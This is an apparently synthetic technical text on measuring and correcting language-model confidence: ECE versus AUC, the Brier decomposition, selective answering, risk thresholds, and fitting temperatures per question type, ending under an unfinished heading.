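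Fitting a separate temperature for each question type can change the order of answers in a list that mixes types. Suppose a yes/no answer has a confidence of 0.80 and a multiple-choice answer has 0.75. With a temperature of 2 for yes/no questions and 1 for multiple-choice questions, the yes/no answer drops to 0.67 and falls below the multiple-choice answer. The order among the yes/no answers stays the same, so their own AUC doesn't change, but the AUC of the whole list can. This matters for software that applies one threshold to all types, although the model's confidence separates right yes/no answers from wrong ones no better than before.

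### What the Brier score combines

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts. Put all answers with the same confidence in one group, and let w_k be the share of answers in group k, c_k their confidence, a_k their accuracy and a the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ_k w_k (c_k − a_k)² − Σ_k w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The sum containing c_k measures miscalibration and is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The subtracted sum is the resolution, which is large when some groups are much more accurate than others. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

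The table applies this to the earlier model that answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, with equal numbers of each.

| Confidence on easy and hard questions | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

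The overconfident model in the last row has a slightly worse Brier score than the model that always reports 0.7, but correcting its confidence would improve its score to 0.17. This kind of correction can't help the model that always reports 0.7, because that model gives easy and hard questions the same confidence.

Resolution and AUC both reflect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but resolution, unlike AUC, can't exceed the uncertainty, which is 0.21 at an accuracy of 70% and only 0.0475 at 95%. A very accurate model therefore gets a low Brier score even if its confidence is uninformative. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes Brier scores awkward to compare between models. It also reports a rescaled version, which is 0 for a predictor that always gives the model's average accuracy and 1 for a perfect predictor.

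If the bins contain a range of confidences, the three parts no longer add up exactly. As with ECE, chance inflates miscalibration when the groups are small, and it also inflates resolution.

### Evidence that the two measures part ways

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of getting a confidence score from 11 language models. One of their four datasets was PopQA, which contains factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table shows averages across the 11 models for 1,000 test questions.

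| Method | Source of the confidence number | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | a statistic of the network's attention weights | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Hidden Score | a statistic of its internal states | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| P(IK) | a classifier that reads the internal states at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Calib1 | a separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| SAPLMA | a classifier that reads the internal states at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 |
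| Platt scaling | the likelihood of the answer after a fitted correction | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | the probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Sequence likelihood | the token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Boosted probability | token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | the model's own estimate in words or numbers | 0.61 | 0.66 |

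The two methods with the lowest ECE had the two lowest AUCs. The same was true on SciQ, a set of science questions, where Attention Score had an ECE of 0.02 and an AUC of 0.55. A score that stays close to the average accuracy would produce this pattern. Boosted probability was off by 58 points on average but ranked answers better than every other method except SAPLMA. Someone who chose between these methods by ECE alone would pick one that gives little help in finding mistakes.

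As theory predicts, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.39 to 0.28 but left the AUC at 0.84, because it stretches and shifts the likelihood scores without changing their order. The models in this comparison are old by current standards, and GPT-4o judged which answers were right, so the individual figures may not carry over to newer models. The distinction between ECE and AUC still applies to models of any generation.

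A study of court cases found a large calibration error that AUC alone would have missed. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the facts of 200 cases and asked it to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, as it had in half of them. The model's overall probability of a violation had an AUC of 0.830 and an ECE of 0.158. Saka then had the model score each paragraph separately and combined the scores with several formulas for weighing evidence. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.816, but the ECE rose to 0.457.

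One of these formulas compares every paragraph's score with the share of violations in the training data, 89.8%, so a paragraph that the model scores at 0.70 counts as evidence against a violation. In one case where the court found a violation, the nine paragraphs had an average score of 0.79, but the formula gave a probability of only 0.12. An error that pushes most cases in the same direction can leave much of their order intact. With GPT-5.5 the pipeline damaged the ranking more, lowering the AUC from 0.851 to 0.783. Simply averaging Opus's paragraph scores gave an ECE of 0.160.

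### Easy and hard questions in one list

Combining easy and hard questions in one test can raise the AUC even if the model can't identify its mistakes within either group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from an easy source and 100 from a hard one, getting 95 and 55 right. It gives every easy-source answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard-source answer 0.55. Within each source all confidences are equal, so the AUC is 0.5. The AUC for the combined set is 0.77, because most of the right answers come from the easy source and most of the wrong ones from the hard source.

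Xia and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the confidence score depended only on a question's difficulty. They gave 100,000 questions difficulties drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated ten right or wrong answers for each. The score's ECE was close to zero and its AUC was 0.83, although it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence. P(IK) also can't distinguish between different answers to a question, because it reads only the question, but it still had an AUC of 0.82 on PopQA.

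Which AUC is relevant depends on the questions the software will receive. If a company's software will receive the same mixture of easy and hard questions as the test, recognising the hard ones is useful, and the AUC of the whole list is the right figure. Software that will receive only tenancy agreements should be judged by the AUC on tenancy agreements. Adding familiar, easy questions to a set of unfamiliar ones can raise the AUC without any improvement on the unfamiliar questions, so testers should report the AUC for each source separately.

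Pooling can also lower the AUC. If the model is underconfident on the easy source and overconfident on the hard one, wrong answers to hard questions can have higher confidence than right answers to easy ones, even if the ranking within each source is perfect.

### How uncertain an AUC is

The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the rarer kind of answer, which for an accurate model is the wrong ones. For each wrong answer, the tester can find the share of right answers with higher confidence. The AUC is the average of these shares, so if there are only 25 wrong answers, it is an average of 25 numbers. Its standard deviation is approximately

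√(s_w² / n_w + s_r² / n_r),

where n_w and n_r are the numbers of wrong and right answers. The tester gets s_w as the standard deviation of the shares just described, and s_r in the same way from the share of wrong answers below each right one.

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, s_w and s_r are both about 0.22 at an AUC of 0.8. On a 500-question test with 475 right and 25 wrong answers, the measured AUC then has a standard deviation of 0.045 and a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.89. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, the interval is 0.76 to 0.84. Adding questions that the model nearly always gets right barely narrows the interval.

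Del and colleagues found a similar difference between small and large tests. The AUC of stated confidence was 0.664 ± 0.076 on 60 competition math problems and 0.787 ± 0.010 on 1,351 other math questions. These margins come from redrawing the models' answers to the same questions, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Sampling noise biases ECE upward, but not AUC. If confidence is uninformative, the AUC is as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. A bootstrap over groups of related questions estimates the AUC's uncertainty well if there are enough wrong answers.

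Label mistakes can make the measured AUC much too low, though. In the earlier example, where a model is right on 95% of two-option questions and 5% of the labels are wrong, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the true AUC is 0.90, the measured one is about 0.70. For an accurate model, it is therefore worth having people check the labels of all the answers marked wrong, as well as the random sample of all labels.

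### Answering only when confident

Selective answering means accepting only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold and leaving the rest to a person. Raising the threshold removes mistakes but also some right answers. With a better ranking, fewer right answers are lost in removing the same number of mistakes.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated this loss by simulating 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidences of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for language models, and then corrected the confidences until they were almost perfectly calibrated. With an AUC of 0.71, cutting the errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.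 In the studies they reviewed, AUCs on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

The 5% refers to all questions, including those left unanswered. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would leave only about 2 of every 100 questions answered, given the distributions used in the simulation.

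These figures depend on the shape of the distributions as well as on the AUC. Suppose two models each give 75 right and 25 wrong answers. The first model gives half of its right answers higher confidence than any wrong one, and the other half are randomly mixed with the wrong ones. The second gives half of its wrong answers lower confidence than any right one, and the other half are randomly mixed with the right ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75. The first can give half of its right answers without making a mistake. The second can discard 12 or 13 wrong answers without losing any right ones, but raising the threshold further still leaves about 14% of the remaining answers wrong.

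This is why Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off. An accuracy–rejection curve shows the accuracy of the accepted answers for each share of questions rejected. Saka's results also show why one AUC isn't enough. When accepted predictions had to be 95% accurate, almost none of the 200 cases could be decided automatically using Opus's own probability. A score based on word frequencies had almost the same AUC, 0.831, but allowed 42% of cases to be decided automatically. The 42% figure is probably too high, because Saka fitted a correction on the same cases, but the difference is large.

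Pacchiardi and colleagues tested small programs that predict from a question's text whether a language model will answer it correctly. They used the curve to find the share of questions that could be accepted with error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. This share dropped sharply at the stricter limits, and the best combination of model and predictor changed with the limit. They trained the predictors on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the shares were lower on an unfamiliar collection of reasoning tasks. Most of the predictors were barely better than chance even on familiar questions, so these results are weak evidence about the models' own confidence.

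Rescaling can't improve the ranking of yes/no answers and improves the ranking of other types only incidentally, so a developer who needs a much better ranking needs more information. Del and colleagues got some by sampling a second full answer to every question. On mathematics tasks, stated confidence from one sample had an average AUC of 0.713. Averaging stated confidence with the agreement between the two samples raised it to 0.842. The gain was about 6 points in the sciences and the humanities.

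### Decisions with a limit on risk

Some software can't leave doubtful cases to a person. It has to allow or block a message, or keep or discard a document, and one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies such decisions on six datasets. The software blocks a message or keeps a document by default, and allows the message or discards the document only if its score is below a threshold. The risk is the share of allowed messages that are harmful, or of discarded documents that are relevant.

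They chose thresholds on labelled data using Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if the labelled examples provide strong evidence that the risk is within the limit. This keeps the chance of accepting any overly risky threshold to at most 10%. Even with no errors, the procedure requires at least 15 examples below the threshold for a risk limit of 15%, and at least 45 for a limit of 5%.

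The smallest Kev model had an ECE of 0.051 on Stack Overflow documents, and its probability that a document is relevant had an AUC of 0.599. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, which included documents from Stack Overflow, its ECE worsened to 0.160 but its AUC rose to 0.810. With a risk limit of 15%, the procedure found no acceptable threshold for the original model. For the fine-tuned model, it found one that discarded 50% of the irrelevant documents, and 13.4% of the discarded documents were relevant.

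Messoudi and Mansar explain how this can happen with an equation. If S is the score, m(S) the true share of relevant documents at that score and τ the threshold, then

risk = average of S below τ + average of (m(S) − S) below τ.

For a perfectly calibrated model, the second average is zero and the risk can't exceed τ. But ECE averages the errors over all documents, while the risk depends only on those below the threshold. If a tenth of the documents score below a threshold of 0.15 and the ECE is 0.05, all of the error could be in that tenth. Those scores would then be off by 0.50 on average, and the risk could be as high as 0.65.

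In the Stack Overflow example, poor ranking is the simpler explanation. The original model gave none of the 1,000 test documents a score below 0.15, so using the limit as the threshold would have discarded nothing. Even without the extra statistical margin, no threshold met the limit on the labelled data. About half of the documents were relevant, and the model couldn't pick out a group in which relevant ones were rare.

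Qwen3Guard, a small model for detecting unsafe text, by contrast ranked well (AUC 0.968) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.474) on a test of prompt injections, which are texts with instructions meant to hijack a language model. With a threshold of 0.15, it let through nearly all the harmless texts, but 47.8% of what it let through was an attack. With a threshold chosen from labelled data, it let through 93.1% of the harmless texts, and 13.5% of what it let through was an attack. Good ranking and enough labelled examples can therefore make up for very poor calibration.

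### Choosing the measure

The right measure depends on what the user wants to do with the confidence number.

| Practical question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How many of the answers above 90% confidence will be wrong? | confidence against accuracy in that range |
| Which answers should a person check first? | AUC of confidence |
| How many questions can the model answer with at most 5% errors? | accuracy–rejection curve |
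| Can a threshold separate harmful messages from harmless ones? | AUC of P(yes), then the risk below a threshold chosen on labelled data |
| Are the probabilities good enough to weigh costs against benefits? | log loss or Brier score, with ECE |
| Could rescaling the confidence fix the problem? | miscalibration and resolution in the Brier score |

Calibration matters more on unfamiliar questions, because a threshold chosen on labelled data is reliable only for questions like those in that data. Without labels for the new questions, the user has to take the confidence numbers at face value, but Jev's calibration error, for example, changed greatly between the datasets that Messoudi and Mansar tested. It makes sense to check the AUC before correcting the confidence, because if the AUC is close to 0.5, a correction won't help much in deciding which answers to accept.

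## Fitting one temperature per question type

Dividing a model's logits by a single number, the temperature, often removes most of its overconfidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing the top option. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same kind of scaling to test whether yes/no probabilities were calibrated.

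### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on the calibration split, and store each question's type, its right answer and the logits of all its options.
3. For each question type, find the temperature T that minimises the log loss over that type's n questions, where z_i are the logits of question i and y_i is its right answer:

   L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i ln softmax(z_i / T)_{y_i}

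4. In use, divide the logits of every new question by the temperature for its type before applying the softmax.

The model runs only once on each calibration question. After that, trying another temperature takes only a little arithmetic on the stored logits.

Suppose the gap between the two logits is 4 for every yes/no question in the calibration split. The model's confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98, but only 80% of its answers are right. Log loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.80, so the best temperature satisfies

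1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.80.

This gives exp(4/T) = 4, and therefore T = 4 / ln 4, or about 2.9.

| Temperature | Gap after division | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2.9 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Geuter and colleagues publish the logits for a real request to Jeff-1.0-Large, the largest model in their first release. The model had to choose which team should handle a ticket from a customer who wanted a refund because a shop had charged them twice for one order. The model's temperature for choice questions was 1.52.

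| Team | Logit | Probability before | Logit / 1.52 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 26.41 | 0.933 | 17.38 | 0.842 |
| Technical | 19.65 | 0.001 | 12.93 | 0.010 |
| Refund | 23.77 | 0.066 | 15.64 | 0.148 |

Billing's lead over refund shrinks from 2.64 to 1.74, so the odds between them fall from 14:1 to about 6:1. The answer is still billing, but software that accepts answers above 90% confidence would have accepted it before the correction and would now send it to a person.

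### Why question types need different temperatures

The same lead in logits gives a different confidence depending on the number of options. The table shows the top option's confidence when it leads each of the others by 4, before and after applying the temperature of 2.9 from the yes/no example.

| Number of options | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
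| 4 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

If the model answers 78% of the 16-option questions correctly, it was already calibrated on them, and the yes/no temperature would make it 57 points underconfident. Choice questions also differ from one another in the temperature they need. In *ufakzeka-karar*, a report on an open Turkish decision model, Teke (2026) therefore tried a separate temperature for each combination of question type and range of option counts.

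Score questions differ because neighbouring levels often fit a text almost equally well. A gap between the model's top two answers that reliably separates billing from sales may be much weaker evidence that a customer is frustrated rather than mildly annoyed.

Training can also treat the question types differently. Teke added the ranked probability score to the training loss for score questions only. The smallest *Beveridge* model computes yes/no probabilities through a separate path that can use exact comparisons of amounts and dates.

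These differences can reverse the direction of the correction. When Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures to Jev's answers on their calibration questions, they got 1.73 for choice, 0.69 for yes/no and 2.37 for score. Jev was overconfident on choice and score questions but underconfident on yes/no questions, so correcting all three with a single temperature would have made at least one type worse.

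### Finding the minimum

Finding the best temperature is easy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single minimum if the calibration split contains at least one wrong answer, so a search can't get stuck at a worse temperature. At this minimum, the average logit of the right answers equals the average logit expected under the model's probabilities.

In the yes/no example, suppose the two logits are 4 and 0. The right answer has the higher logit 80% of the time, so its logit averages 3.2. Under the model's probabilities, this average would be 4 times the model's confidence, which is 3.93 at a temperature of 1 (too high) and 2.39 at a temperature of 10 (too low). The best temperature is therefore between 1 and 10, and the developer can find it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range and keeping the half that contains the best temperature.

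Guo and colleagues use L-BFGS, a general optimization method that follows the slope of the loss. Rastogi also uses it, but searches over the logarithm of the temperature, which keeps the temperature positive. *Beveridge* compares the log loss at eight temperatures: 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0.

Such a grid is coarse but usually adequate. If the best temperature were 1.35, answers that are right 80% of the time would get a confidence of 83% at 1.2 or 78% at 1.5. The grid's upper limit is a bigger problem, because some models need temperatures well above 3. If the best value is at the end of the grid, the developer should extend the grid.

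If every calibration answer is right, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, where the model would be 100% confident in every answer. A perfect score is most likely to happen by chance in a small calibration split. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time answers 20 questions without a mistake about one time in eight. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, or adding a small penalty that keeps the fitted temperature away from extremes.

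### One temperature or several

A separate temperature for each question type suits that type better but is fitted to fewer questions. Rastogi therefore first fits one temperature to all the calibration questions. Then, for each type with at least ten calibration questions, he fits a factor that multiplies this common temperature. If the common temperature is 1.5 and the yes/no factor is 1.2, he divides yes/no logits by 1.8. He limits the common temperature to between 0.05 and 20 and the factors to between 0.5 and 5.

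Unless these limits take effect, the product equals the temperature that a separate fit for that type would give. The two levels therefore matter only for rare types, which use the common temperature if they have fewer than ten questions.

Ten answers is a very low minimum, though. In the yes/no example with a gap of 4, seven right answers out of ten give a temperature of 4.7, eight give 2.9 and nine give 1.8. If the true accuracy is 80%, all ten answers will be right about one time in nine, and then only the lower limit keeps the temperature from falling to zero.

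The fit soon becomes stable with more questions. The fitted confidence in this example equals the accuracy on the calibration split, so its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 4 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.8 points with 500. A few hundred questions of each type is a more sensible minimum, and the minimum is higher if many of them share a text or template.

To choose how many temperatures to use, Teke fitted four versions on 80% of his validation questions: no temperature, one for all questions, one per question type, and one per type and range of option counts. He then chose the version with the lowest log loss on the other 20%, or a simpler one if its loss was within 0.001 of the lowest. This led him to use one temperature per type for his first model and a single temperature of 1.26 for the model he released.

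A good default is to fit one temperature per question type, but use the extra temperatures only when they improve predictions on held-out questions. This takes very little compute. The held-out questions should still resemble the ones the model will face, and the next section covers cases where they don't.

### One right answer or a distribution of answers

When annotators disagree, a developer can fit the temperature to the most popular answer or to the distribution of votes. With soft labels, where y_ik is the share of votes for option k on question i, the loss becomes

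L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k y_ik ln softmax(z_i / T)_k.

Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on every question in a yes/no set, and the model always chooses the majority answer with a logit gap of 2, which gives 88% confidence. Fitting the temperature to the vote shares gives 2 / ln(7/3), or about 2.4, and lowers confidence to 70%. Fitting it to the majority answers pushes it towards zero, because the model's answers match every label.

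Rastogi fits to the soft labels so that sources with a lot of disagreement don't make the model overconfident. The scheme he adapted comes from Unsloth, an open-source fine-tuning library, and is used for Clef, an open decision model from Cloudflare. It uses one-hot labels, which give the chosen answer a probability of 1 and all others 0. As with test labels, the choice between soft and one-hot labels depends on whether the software has to predict the majority's decision or how opinions are divided.

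### Whether to allow temperatures below 1

A temperature below 1 is the correct fit for an underconfident model. If a model is 70% confident in its yes/no answers but right 85% of the time, the best temperature is about 0.49. Geuter and colleagues replace every fitted value below 1 with 1, so their procedure cannot raise confidence. Rastogi and the *Beveridge* developers allow values below 1.

The limit leaves the model in the example 15 points underconfident, but it protects against a calibration split that happens to be too easy, which matters mostly on unfamiliar questions. Unnecessary caution usually does less harm than unwarranted confidence, since it sends extra answers to a person instead of letting mistakes through. The limit is therefore reasonable for a general-purpose model whose future use is uncertain, but a company with 500 representative labelled questions has less reason to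 adopt it.

### Fitted values and their effect

The table lists fitted temperatures for several models. The Jeff-1.1 models are the second release from Geuter and colleagues, and Gemma 4 31B is the model that Jeff-1.1-Large was trained from.

| Model | Choice | Yes/no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 5.96 | 7.24 | 7.24 |
| Gemma 4 12B, untrained | 3.84 | 4.67 | 5.68 |
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
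| Jeff-1.1-Medium | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Beveridge-Large-C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Beveridge-Pro-C-Web | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Teke's first model | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.05 |

A fitted temperature depends on the calibration questions as well as the model, so small differences between the rows mean little. The drop from Gemma to Jeff is too large for differences in the questions to explain. Training on decisions removed most of the overconfidence. On the same calibration questions, untrained Gemma 4 31B had temperatures of 6 to 7, while versions trained with the earlier Jeff recipe averaged 1.47, 1.31 and 1.25.

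Much of Gemma's overconfidence seems to come from instruction tuning. Geuter and colleagues gave the same plain prompt to Gemma 4 31B with and without this training. The instruction-tuned version was 14.7 points overconfident on OpenDecisions and needed temperatures between 4.2 and 6.0, while the version without it was 1.6 points underconfident and needed temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8. This pattern isn't general, since the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B was 0.8 points overconfident with instruction tuning and 10.2 points overconfident without it.

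Applying the fitted temperatures raised untrained Gemma 4 31B's combined score on OpenDecisions from 72.9 to 79.6, close to Jev's 80.1. The calibration part of the score rose from 58.6 to 84.0 for choice questions, from 79.7 to 90.5 for yes/no questions, and from 72.9 to 87.6 for score questions. Models trained with the first Jeff recipe had much less overconfidence to correct, and their combined score rose only from 81.9 to 84.4.

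On score questions, the temperature also lowered Gemma's accuracy score from 64.5 to 54.1. These answers are graded by the expected level, which a high temperature pulls towards the middle of the scale. Suppose the four levels of customer frustration, numbered 0 to 3, have logits of 0, 1, 2 and 4. At a temperature of 1, the expected level is 2.76, which is closest to "angry". At a temperature of 3, it is 2.05, which is closest to "frustrated", although "angry" still has the highest probability. Software that acts on the expected level needs a new accuracy test after the temperature is fitted.

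### What one number per type can't repair

A single temperature moves the confidence of all answers of a type in the same direction. Rastogi points out that it therefore can't correct a model that is overconfident on one source and underconfident on another. For example, untrained Gemma answered all 160 negation questions in OpenDecisions correctly, so high confidence was justified. But the fitted temperatures lowered its confidence, and its combined score on these questions fell from 100 to 94.3.

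A single temperature can also fail when the calibration error varies with confidence. Suppose half the yes/no questions have a logit gap of 4 and the other half a gap of 1. The model is 98% confident on the first half but right on 80% of it, while on the second half its confidence and accuracy are both 73%. The first half needs a temperature of 2.9 and the second needs no correction.

A temperature of about 2.5 gives the lowest log loss for both halves together. At that temperature, confidence is 83% in the first half and 60% in the second, which leaves the model 3 points overconfident on the first and 13 points underconfident on the second. The first half is fitted better because log loss is more sensitive to errors at large gaps. A temperature of about 1.8 would make average confidence equal average accuracy, but the model would be 10 points overconfident on the first half and 10 points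 underconfident on the second.

A company that asks the same question repeatedly and has enough labelled answers can fit a temperature for that question alone. This helps when the questions within a type differ from one another, as Gemma's results on negation suggest. When the error varies within a single question, the company needs a more flexible correction instead.

### Adding an offset

Platt scaling adds a second number to the temperature. If d is the yes logit minus the no logit, the corrected probability is

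P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·d + b))).

The scale a is the inverse of a temperature. The offset b shifts all answers towards yes or towards no, which a temperature can't do. The developer fits both by minimising log loss.

The model in the earlier example gives half its questions a P(yes) of 0.8 and the other half a P(yes) of 0.2. The correct answer is yes for 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. The model's confidence in its top answer already matches its accuracy, at 80%, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Platt scaling with a = 1.10 and b = −0.67 corrects both groups exactly.

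An offset can change answers as well as confidence. In this example, every question with an original P(yes) between 0.50 and 0.65 switches from yes to no. This improves accuracy if the model really leans towards yes, but a badly estimated offset lowers it. An offset is worth fitting when the average P(yes) clearly differs from the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. With 400 independent questions, chance alone produces a difference of up to about 5 points, so a smaller lean is hard to detect.

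For questions with K options, the equivalent is matrix scaling, which replaces each option's logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset. It has K² + K numbers to fit, or 272 for 16 options. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better. Mattei and Loureiro report that later versions of matrix scaling with penalties against extreme values can compete with it. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only such linear correction that never changes the model's answers. In a typed decision model, the first option may be "billing" in one request and "phishing" in the next, so separate offsets make sense only for a recurring question with fixed options.

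### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises. It sorts the calibration answers by confidence and merges neighbours whenever the higher-confidence ones are less accurate. Suppose equal numbers of answers at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have accuracies of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a corrected confidence of 0.65. The resulting step function can fix overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another.

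The method estimates each step from only the answers that fall within it, so it needs much more data than fitting a temperature does. If 2,500 answers were split evenly into ten steps, each about 80% accurate, the standard deviation of each step's measured accuracy would be 2.5 percentage points. With 250 answers, it would be 8 points.

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, used a variant that shows when a step has too little data. For each new question, their method fits the staircase twice, once as if the right answer were no and once as if it were yes. This gives two values for P(yes), p₀ and p₁, which combine into

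p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

If a step holds nine calibration questions and six have the answer yes, adding the new question gives 6/10 if its answer is assumed to be no and 7/10 if it is assumed to be yes. The combined probability is 0.64. With 900 questions in the step, the two fractions would be almost identical.

The experiment tested Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, with about 2,500 questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. The method gave better calibration than temperature scaling for every pair of answer tokens tested. However, both sets of questions came from one dataset, and the theory behind the method assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The method is therefore a good choice for a recurring question with thousands of labels, but riskier for unfamiliar questions.

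An isotonic regression curve fitted to mixed questions has the same main weakness as a temperature fitted to them. Teke used one such curve for all question types to turn his model's top probability into an expected error rate. On a Turkish benchmark, 6.2% of the answers with an expected accuracy of at least 90% were wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% increased the error rate to 8.5%. Of the 213 answers that met the higher threshold, 148 were about recognising attacks on language models, and these included all 18 mistakes.

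### Changes after the fit

Later steps in the software can undo the correction. The serving code of Geuter and colleagues moves every P(yes) between 0.2 and 0.8 out of that range, so an accurate 0.65 becomes 0.801. They presumably added this step because the JevBench leaderboard counts yes/no answers with probabilities in that range as wrong.

Changes to the model also require a new fit. The *Beveridge* developers found that merging the small set of trained weights into the main model changed 1.7% of its answers through rounding alone, so they decided against merging. Geuter and colleagues fit new temperatures for every saved version of a model they evaluate, with a separate set for answers the model gives after writing out some reasoning. The safest rule is to fit the temperatures last, using the same software that will answer real questions, and to compute the calibration error from that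 software's final output.

### Free-text answers and models without scores

For free-text answers, one temperature can scale the logits of every token. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues fitted such a temperature on a calibration set in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026). They then sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated a confidence for each group. On short factual questions, a single temperature gave better calibration than Platt scaling or a separate temperature for each token. They argue that the more flexible methods adapt too closely to filler words. They tested three models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With free-text answers, unlike choice questions, the temperature affects which answers the model produces, so accuracy needs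 checking too.

If a model returns option probabilities but no logits, the tester can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives exactly the same result:

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

This fails if the service rounds small probabilities to zero, so the tester should first replace zeros with a small positive number.

If a model provides neither logits nor probabilities, the tester can use the model's stated confidence, or the agreement between its repeated answers, and fit a correction to whether each answer was right. Platt scaling can be used with ln(c / (1 − c)) in place of d, where c is the confidence, capped at a value such as 0.99 to avoid infinite values. If the model uses only a few round values, it is simpler to replace each value with the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence on the calibration split. For example,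 if answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 72% of the time, the corrected confidence is 72%.

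## Whether a fitted temperature holds on unfamiliar questions

A fitted temperature is right only as long as the same lead in logits goes with the same accuracy. The yes/no model in the previous section had a gap of 4 between its two logits on every question and was right 80% of the time, so its best temperature was 2.9. Suppose a company now uses it on tenancy agreements, where the gap is still 4 but only 65% of the answers are right. The model still reports a confidence of 0.80, so it is 15 points overconfident. The best temperature for these questions would be

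4 / ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 6.5.

The old temperature is still better than none. It gives a log loss of 0.71 on the new questions, compared with 1.42 without a temperature and 0.65 at a temperature of 6.5. But reporting 50% for every answer, which uses no information about the questions, would do slightly better, at 0.69.

On easier questions, the temperature itself causes the error. If 98% of the answers with a gap of 4 are right, the model's confidence is already accurate, and applying a temperature of 2.9 makes it 18 points underconfident.

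A fitted temperature can still work when accuracy falls. If the gap between the model's logits on tenancy agreements shrank from 4 to 1.8 as accuracy fell to 65%, the temperature of 2.9 would give a confidence of 0.65, which matches the accuracy. So the temperature carries over if the gap shrinks on questions the model answers less reliably, by an amount that matches the drop in accuracy.

Researchers have known for years that a fitted temperature often fails on unfamiliar data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperatures to image classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on increasingly blurred or noisy ones. The classifiers were well calibrated on unaltered images, but their calibration error grew as the blur or noise increased. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early language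 models, BERT and RoBERTa, on pairs of datasets for the same kind of task. Fitting a temperature worked well on new questions from the training dataset. On the other dataset, training the model on softened labels, which give the wrong options a little probability, helped more than fitting a temperature.

### Temperatures carried to new data

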